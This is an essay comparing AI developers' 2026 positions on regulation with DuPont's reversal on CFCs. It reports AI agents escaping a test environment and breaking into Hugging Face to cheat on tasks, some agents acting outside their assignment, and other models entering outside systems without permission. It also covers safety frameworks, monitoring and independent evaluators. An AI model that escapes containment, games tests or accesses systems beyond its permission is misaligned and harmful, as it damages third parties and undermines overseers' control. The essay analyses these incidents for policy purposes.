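AI developers also made an unexpected discovery in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a computing environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident." Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

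OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents joined the attack although they recognized that it was outside their assignment, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

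Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like the early case against CFCs, his argument combines an observed mechanism with a forecast of how much worse the harm will become. The mechanism is better established than Molina and Rowland's was in 1974, since agents did attack outside systems, but the forecast is less certain because no model of AI progress is as well grounded as atmospheric chemistry.

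The incident clearly affected the industry. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described it as a canonical event that had jolted researchers and executives into a new understanding of safety, and reported that OpenAI had helped rally the industry behind an open letter of warning that week. In his post of 9 September, Lehane supported requiring companies to notify an organization when their models had broken through its security and reached its protected systems or data. This rule would cover what happened at Hugging Face and would bind OpenAI itself, so the incident very probably prompted the request or at least strengthened it.

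Evidence from July cannot explain what developers asked for before then. In June, Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, when models were far weaker, but argued against government approval in 2025, as models improved. If developers' demands depended only on the evidence of danger, OpenAI's should have grown stronger over those two years.

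### Missed warnings and the limits of the investigation

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. According to its technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator-level control of an internal system. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents kept using the system heavily until it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. It did not notice the later attack until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

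Ozone researchers had made a similar mistake. Andersen and colleagues write that Japanese, British and other Antarctic stations recorded a drop in ozone of about 20% in 1981, but none published that year's results or checked with the others. The British team raised the alarm four years later. In both cases, the people holding the data did not recognize what it meant. A rule that companies must act on firm evidence does little good if nobody puts the evidence together.

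The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also less independent than the Ozone Trends Panel. NASA led the panel, which had one member from industry and access to almost all the relevant measurements. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could remove any information that was not public. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. They also admit that they worried while drafting and editing about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. Disclosing these limits makes the report more credible, but the limits show how much outsiders depend on a company's goodwill for evidence about its own models.

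METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models are helping to build their successors. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic.

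Three days earlier, Lehane had written that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today." The two men mostly defined the term differently. Lehane meant AI systems that drive successive generations of development on their own, while Amodei described an early stage in which people still take part. Lehane agreed that AI was accelerating some research, and said that OpenAI's agents could do certain tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

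Faster work on some tasks does not speed up the whole of research by the same amount. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

If AI does half the work of research ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.55), because people still take as long as before to do the other half. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, research goes about 5.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.19). The danger depends heavily on how much of the work still needs people, and the developers know far more about that than anyone outside.

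Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission, but governments would need access to AI companies' internal models and research records to check Lehane's or Amodei's description of this progress. Lehane called for governments to develop common measures of it, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would let outsiders observe it.

### The skeptics

Some skeptics accept the facts of the Hugging Face incident but read less into them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI," and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced hacking, made them less likely to refuse, and left weaknesses in the barriers around them. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. On this reading,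 the incident was mainly a containment failure that better engineering could fix.

Weak barriers explain how the agents escaped better than they explain why the agents attacked a company without being asked to. But the test encouraged persistence and hacking, so the incident is weak evidence about how the same models would behave in ordinary use. It is stronger evidence about the risks inside AI companies, where researchers run powerful models with fewer safeguards. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, was much more alarmed and called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

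Others suspect the companies' motives. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and David Sacks has accused the developers of feeding a panic to win favorable rules. According to Andersen and colleagues, some skeptics similarly accused the large chemical producers of inventing ozone depletion so that they could sell HFCs when their CFC patents expired. The producers did hope to profit from the substitutes, but the ozone loss was real. When a company stands to gain from a claim, there is good reason to check it independently, but the claim may still be true.

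OpenAI's account of the incident is also not very flattering. OpenAI admits that staff let the tests continue after an alarm, a detail that a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to include. But Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long.

### Safety frameworks as conditional pledges

AI developers have made promises like DuPont's in their safety frameworks. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

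| Developer | Could halt release? | Could halt development? | Covers AI that speeds up AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Not by name; covers loss of control |

These plans are much more specific than DuPont's pledge. They list particular dangers, and most set out when the company will test for them. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Anthropic's comparable threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical education.

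A company can run experiments to estimate how much a model helps, but it still has to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant." Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. xAI relied more on numerical scores, which are easier to check, but a model can score below the threshold and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. The European Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable levels of risk.

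Most of the frameworks also contain a second condition that DuPont's pledge lacked. When a model crosses a threshold, the company may continue the project if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, for example, will not release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires adequate safeguards during development. The company therefore judges both how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work, and it has a commercial interest in both answers.

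All twelve frameworks describe some form of oversight, but the companies still make most of these judgments. At OpenAI, an internal safety group approves the descriptions of the risks the company will track. Lehane himself wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules." The law has begun to change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, whereas DuPont's advertisement created no comparable obligation.

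The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in these plans. It happened during internal testing, so a promise to delay a model's release would not have prevented it. As of December 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It had no separate category for models that pursue a goal in ways their developer forbids, although Google DeepMind's framework included misalignment and xAI's included loss of control. OpenAI required an alignment test before wide internal use of Astra, the model that followed.

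Companies can also revise their frameworks. By December 2025 Anthropic's was at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0, and all twelve companies had reserved the right to make further changes. They need some freedom to do this, because a threshold written in 2023 could miss a danger that researchers discovered in 2026. But the same freedom lets a company loosen a promise just before it would cost the company money. DuPont left its pledge in place for 13 years and was able to keep selling CFCs because it alone decided what counted as reputable evidence.

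## Which explanation fits the firms that moved and those that did not

Allied-Signal and ICI had the same ozone report as DuPont in March 1988 but acted on it more slowly. An explanation of DuPont's reversal therefore also has to explain why other companies held out. The same problem arises with AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their positions on regulation considerably since 2025, while Microsoft and Meta have hardly changed theirs.

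### Six developers and four conditions

The explanations for DuPont's reversal suggest four conditions that could make an AI developer willing to accept limits. Two are commercial, since a company can profit from a safer product or from rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it. The entries below are judgments based on each developer's public statements and actions.

| Developer | Safer product to sell | Advantage over rivals | Exposure to stricter or uneven rules | Evidence it accepts | Date and strength of shift |
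|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly; it has a reputation for safety but no separate product | Likely; it already does much of the required work | High; state laws, and a forced withdrawal of two models | Has warned of catastrophe since at least 2023 | June to November 2026; strong, though it already favored rules |
| OpenAI | No | Likely, for the same reason | High; state laws, and a restricted release | The Hugging Face incident and faster progress | September to November 2026; the largest change |
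| Google | No | Possible | Moderate; state laws | Hassabis accepts the case for pacing | Summer and autumn 2026; moderate |
| Microsoft | No | Possible | Moderate; state laws | Suleyman calls regulation necessary | No clear shift since 2023 |
| Meta | No | Unlikely, if review falls hardest on open-weight models | Moderate; state and European laws | Disclosed an incident, but does not think it justifies government review | September 2026; weak, voluntary audits only |
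| SpaceXAI | No | Unclear | Moderate; state laws | Musk has warned of the danger since at least 2023 | September 2026; an endorsement without a detailed plan |

The safer-product explanation cannot explain why Anthropic and Meta differ, because none of the six developers has an equivalent of HFC-134a. State laws cannot explain it either, because they apply to all six. The developers do differ in how hard the federal government has pressed them, how much the proposed rules would cost them compared with their rivals, and what their leaders make of the evidence.

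Federal pressure fits the pattern fairly well. Officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, and these two companies have since gone furthest in asking for limits. But they have also had some of the most alarming experiences with their own models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Either the pressure or these experiences could have led the two companies to ask for limits.

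Microsoft proposed licenses for advanced models in 2023, before the state laws or any of these incidents, so a developer can support strong rules without either. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services, so a license requirement would put less of its revenue at risk than it would for Anthropic or OpenAI. That may make support easier, but the pattern does not hold generally, because Anthropic depends almost entirely on its models and asks for more regulation than Microsoft does.

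### Why Meta held out

By August 2026, Meta had disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment, as OpenAI's models had done at Hugging Face. Judging by its public statements, this did not lead Meta to support government review. The company faced the same state laws as its rivals and had already refused to sign the European Code of Practice. If evidence like this or the threat of uneven rules were enough to change a developer's position, Meta should have moved further.

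Meta's history with open-weight models could explain part of the difference, because it built its reputation in AI by letting anyone download its leading Llama models. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can add safeguards after release, limit the model to approved customers or switch it off. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government reviewer would have good reason to be stricter with an open-weight model, and the developer could not offer restricted access as a compromise.

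On this view, Meta's resistance supports the idea that firms back rules that burden their rivals, because Meta is one of the rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, so review before release would burden them less than it would burden Meta. Atochem's position in 1987 was comparable to Meta's. It opposed the Montreal Protocol to the end, while DuPont, which expected a lead in substitutes, supported it.

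The explanation has gaps, however. Zuckerberg's main argument against review, that it puts the American lead at risk, applies to closed models too. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also released open-weight models, though most are smaller or older than their best ones. And Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly, so its past releases may not show what it plans to do. Meta also seems to object more to government control of a release than to outside scrutiny, since it agreed in September 2026 to use independent auditors.

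### Anthropic before the incident and OpenAI after it

Anthropic's support for regulation began too early for the events of summer 2026 to have caused it. Amodei asked for compulsory tests in July 2023. The company proposed a federal power to block dangerous models on 10 June 2026, two days before the government restricted Anthropic's models and about a month before the Hugging Face attack.

Those events can still explain why Amodei asked in November for government power over training and internal use as well, since the attack had shown that the danger was there.

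The earlier support is harder to trace to a single cause. Anthropic could have expected rules to favor it, but that does not explain why it fought a moratorium that would have freed it from state laws. A simpler possibility is that its leaders already believed the forecasts. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he helped found the company, and that many recruits joined because of its safety practices. A company staffed this way will probably accept a warning sooner than its competitors. DuPont had the same advantage on a smaller scale in McFarland.

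OpenAI changed much faster, and almost every event that could explain the change happened in the eleven weeks after the government had it restrict GPT-5.6 in late June. The Hugging Face attack followed in July. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September employees had resigned, former researchers' warnings had spread widely online, and Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers. The Senate talks and the midterm campaign were also under way by then.

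OpenAI has called for companies to report break-ins by their own models, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack influenced its position. Anthropic asked for a defined blocking power with court review. OpenAI has not, though it probably would have if arbitrary federal orders had worried it more. The attack therefore probably changed OpenAI's position more than the restricted release did. The prospect of differing state laws helps to explain why it still wants a single national standard.

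### Statements and costly commitments

Companies with quite different aims can make the same statement in favor of limits, because making it requires little of them. A commitment that uses up money, time or freedom of action is better evidence of what a company wants, because a company that only wanted good publicity would be less likely to make it.

A step is good evidence that a company wants strict limits only if a company that just wants publicity would probably refuse to take it. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that a company is equally likely to want limits or just publicity. If 95% of companies that want limits would sign a voluntary accord, and 85% of those that want publicity would too, a signature raises the chance that the company wants limits only from 50% to about 53% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85)). If 60% of companies that want limits would give up a product, but only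 15% of those that want publicity would, giving one up raises the chance from 50% to 80% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15)).

DuPont took both kinds of step. Its 1986 statement bound no one, including DuPont. In 1988 the company made a promise with conditions, but in doing so it told customers that CFCs had no future, and it could not easily win them back.

| Step | What it cost the company | Who can verify it |
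|---|---|---|
| DuPont supports a limit, 1986 | Very little; it named no figure or date | Anyone could read the statement, but it contained nothing to enforce |
| DuPont promises to stop making CFCs, 1988 | A low-margin product, at first without a deadline | Customers and regulators, who could see whether it still sold CFCs |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Mainly the cost of controls and audits | Auditors, who report to the company's own board |
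| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | At least $1 billion over five years, and some secrecy | The evaluators, though Anthropic can redact their reports |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced November 2026 | At least six weeks | Staff, and evaluators if they have access to training records |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | About two weeks of some training, then eleven days of its most advanced work | Mainly OpenAI's own staff |
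| OpenAI's postponed share offering, September 2026 | Later access to public investors' money | Anyone can see that it has not listed; only its leaders know why |

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft was not among the signatories. The two-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

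1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts.

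The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

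Zuckerberg, who opposes government review, signed the same text as Amodei, who wants the government to be able to stop training. At the White House he stressed that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the signatures about which companies want binding limits. The accord was weaker in one respect than DuPont's 1986 statement, in which the company at least asked governments to restrict every producer.

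The accord was more specific about what companies should do, though, and it may have had some effect. When OpenAI brought in outside assessors that November, it presented them as part of carrying out the accord.

### Anthropic's evaluators and its six-week delay

Anthropic began to carry out its promise of embedded evaluators within a week of making it. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). In October it gave the nonprofit METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

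METR is the more convincing choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and a nonprofit can meet that standard fairly easily. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the products it will test.

The first results, on 5 November, showed that the access was real. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and thought AI itself was responsible for much of the gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it also said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a company that wanted only a favorable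 review would not have welcomed.

Anthropic still controlled most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the material the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep other developers from using the material to speed up their own work. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when they rested on redacted material, but readers cannot check that material. DuPont's promise was easier to check, because outsiders could find out whether it was still selling CFCs without access to confidential research.

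On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and that it could be delayed further if safety work had not progressed enough by then. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident had caused the delay. He argued that six weeks was substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about 12% to 23% of the lead over China.

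Investors did not appear to regard the delay as much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the announcement, though the company also published other news that day, including a discovery about encryption, so the delay may not have caused the rise. Anthropic had completed an $81 billion share offering, the largest on record, eleven days earlier, so the announcement came too late to reduce the offering price.

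Moving staff may end up costing Anthropic more than its 14-day trial of the wait it proposed between models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A company certain of its own proposal could have adopted the full 60 to 90 days, but it alone would have borne the cost.

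Some critics who share Anthropic's concerns were unimpressed. Days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its choice.

### OpenAI's pauses, assessors and postponed share offering

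OpenAI slowed its work twice, each time after one of its models escaped control. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model got out of its test environment. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks and cover some of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

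The second pause was broader and covered both training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at finishing tasks but which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

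These pauses are good evidence that incidents changed what OpenAI did. They are weaker evidence that it wants binding limits, because a company whose containment has failed twice needs to repair it whatever it thinks of regulation. The cost of the pauses is also uncertain. Shortly before the second one, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The pause would have cost less if OpenAI used the freed processors to serve customers, but there is no public record of how it used them.

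OpenAI has begun to turn its response into a rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it held back the model, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working toward full safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough.

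OpenAI has only partly kept another promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Another, METR, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

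Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, but it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreement, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

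OpenAI's most expensive decision may have been to postpone going public. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The size of Anthropic's offering two months later suggests how much money may have been at stake. But OpenAI can still sell shares later, and staying private also lets it avoid the disclosures that public investors require. Poor market conditions or unfinished accounts would have led to the same decision, so the postponement supports Altman's explanation but does not confirm it.

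### How much six companies can settle

No single explanation fits all six developers. The incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses and the stricter requests that followed them. The threat of stricter or uneven rules helps explain why developers want one national standard, but it did not change Meta's position. Advantage over rivals fits the split between Meta and the companies with closed models but does not explain Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium. The prospect of selling a safer product, which may have mattered a great deal to DuPont, has so far explained the least.

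These conclusions are tentative because there are so few cases. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six companies can cover at most six of those combinations. The companies are also not independent, since Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to the same essay within nine hours. DuPont's reversal is the only chemical industry case, and historians still disagree about its cause.

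Motives are the hardest part to test. Maxwell and Briscoe could draw on the recollections of DuPont officials, but they still published their history nine years after the company promised to give up CFCs. Most of what we know about why AI developers changed their positions comes from their own executives' essays and interviews. The antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown could produce better evidence. If the suit survives long enough, the court can require the four companies named in it to hand over internal documents.

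## Where the comparison between CFCs and AI breaks down

The CFCs that DuPont gave up were a small part of its business, outside scientists could measure the damage they did, and the treaty restricting them was one that DuPont's foreign rivals could not easily avoid. AI developers face limits on their main product, hold much of the evidence about its dangers, and compete with Chinese companies that no such treaty restrains. These differences weaken some predictions drawn from DuPont's reversal more than others.

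### Dependence on the product

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987. The Los Angeles Times put the world market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988, and DuPont supplied about a quarter of it, so its CFC business was worth roughly $700 million a year, or about $2 billion in today's money.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from their models. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts their combined annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. A limit that cut this revenue by 2% would cost the two companies as much as DuPont's whole CFC business brought in a year.

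In an essay on why governments have not matched the Montreal Protocol's success in dealing with climate change, Jehn writes that CFCs were "just one chemical among many" for their producers, whereas fossil fuel companies would have almost nothing left without fossil fuels. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the fossil fuel companies in their dependence on one product. This weakens the prediction that AI firms will back limits because they expect to profit from a replacement, especially since no developer has a replacement to sell.

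However, when DuPont promised in 1988 to leave the CFC business, without setting a deadline, that business was becoming more profitable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (1988) cites an analyst's estimate that DuPont's CFC profits rose 50% in 1987. It also reports an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages.

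However, the main proposals for AI would not eliminate the product. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep selling their existing models and train new ones more slowly, which is similar to the cap DuPont supported in 1986. By this comparison, AI developers may accept tests and a slower pace but will resist a ban, and Amodei has rejected even a pause.

Developers that depend on AI also do not always oppose regulation, as Anthropic's record shows. One possible reason is that an accident at any developer could lead governments to ban advanced models, and Anthropic, unlike Google, might not survive a ban.

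Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate regulation would follow the same course as CFC regulation. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread across the many industries that used them, while a few producers stood to gain. They expected the costs of climate policy to fall on a few industries and the benefits to be spread widely. A slowdown in AI would have the same unfavorable pattern as climate policy, because a handful of companies would bear the cost of making everyone safer.

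Maxwell and Briscoe were more hopeful about differences within an industry. Environmentalists can ally with producers that would gain more from a rule than their competitors, forming what Maxwell and Briscoe call coalitions of "the green and the greedy." This applies quite well to AI, where review before release would burden Anthropic less than it would burden Meta.

### Whether outsiders can measure the harm

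Scientists could study CFCs without DuPont's help. In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock, using an instrument he had invented, found that nearly all of the about one billion pounds of CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Outside evaluators of AI models, by contrast, see only what a company lets them see, and Anthropic redacted much of the material that METR's embedded team had found most useful.

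The worst harms from AI are also forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), points out that if advanced AI caused an existential catastrophe, humanity could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. So there may never be an equivalent of the March 1988 report on ozone loss. This weakens the prediction that firms will accept limits once a harm is established, because the worst harm might be established only when it is too late to act.

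However, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol before the evidence of harm from CFCs was settled. In a paper for a May 1987 meeting of President Reagan's Domestic Policy Council, four months before the signing, White House staff wrote that efforts to measure the global ozone trend had produced "inconsistent and inconclusive results" (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). The oldest network of ground instruments showed no trend, while satellites showed a marked decline that might have come from a faulty sensor, a volcanic eruption or changes in the sun. The models were also partly wrong, since measured ozone in the upper stratosphere was as much as 30% to 50% higher than they predicted.

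Officials could compare the forecast benefits of limiting CFCs with the costs. The EPA estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths in the United States among people then alive or born by 2075. The president's economic advisers calculated that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. These estimates rested on medical data, such as an EPA figure that each 1% loss of ozone would raise melanoma cases by 1% to 2%. AI researchers have no agreed figure for how much a given gain in capability raises the chance of a catastrophe.

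The 1987 papers therefore support the idea that a company might accept a mild limit because of a forecast, as DuPont did in 1986. They are weaker evidence that an AI developer would give up a product because of one, since DuPont gave up CFCs only after scientists had measured ozone loss.

A limit on AI also has to be updated more often than a limit on CFCs. A compound does not change once it is listed, although governments argued about which ones to list (the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union at first wanted only CFC-11 and CFC-12). AI laws often use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine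 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, a developer could produce the ability without reaching the threshold in about two years. At a factor of 60 a year, it would take about seven months. To keep covering the ability, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies. That strengthens the prediction that AI rules will favor large firms, even if those firms did not ask for the rules for that purpose.

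### Foreign competitors and open-weight models

The Montreal Protocol made it costly for a country to stay out. Members could not import CFCs in bulk from non-members, and the treaty provided for limits on trade in goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. It also threatened to extend these limits to goods made using CFCs, such as circuit boards. Dugoua argues that these measures made the treaty binding, because a country could not profit by staying out and taking over the production that members gave up. Jehn adds that once the main producing countries had joined, the others could hardly buy the chemicals at all.

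Poorer countries also received help. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) reports that China and India were skeptical during the treaty negotiations, and credits much of the treaty's success to the fund that later paid developing countries to switch. But American officials warned in May 1987 that the exemptions then under discussion for developing countries could double the global production ceiling if fully used.

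Similar measures for AI would work in some cases and fail in others:

| Trade measure | For CFCs | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to import the product from non-members | Customs officers could stop a bulk shipment | Hard, because people can download an open-weight model anywhere |
| Refuse to supply what non-members need | Members could withhold the chemicals | Feasible for advanced chips and the machines that make them |
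| Restrict goods that contain the product | Possible for refrigerators and air conditioners | Hard, because a seller can hide which model runs inside its software |
| Restrict goods made with the product | A threat against products such as circuit boards | Close to impossible, because companies use AI to make so many things |

Chips are the most promising point of control. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the specialized memory and chip-printing machines these factories need. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that the members of an AI treaty deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refuse to join. But smugglers already move chips across borders, and a country that expects a treaty could stockpile chips before it takes effect.

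Chip controls also do little to restrict models that already exist. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train, but only a few to run. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A refrigerator manufacturer that used up its smuggled CFCs had to find more, whereas anyone who has a model can copy it indefinitely. Barnett describes verifying that a developer has deleted every copy as an unsolved problem.

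American AI developers can make a stronger argument against regulation by citing foreign rivals than DuPont could. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so a pause of that length could erase the lead. DuPont's main foreign competitors were in allied countries, so losing sales to them was a commercial problem but not a military one. This difference weakens the prediction that AI firms will ask for a common international rule when they fear stricter rules at home, because they can cite competition with China to argue for no rule at all.

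One reply is that China may be more willing to cooperate than American companies assume. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety advocates could learn from the climate movement, argues that climate campaigners were "(mostly) wrong about China." China refused binding climate targets for years and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. However, China can sell solar panels and would earn nothing comparable by slowing its AI companies, so the example is less encouraging than it looks.

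A better reply is that an AI agreement could start with just two governments. Barnett argues that the United States and China dominate both AI development and world politics, so each could bring its allies into an agreement. He also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

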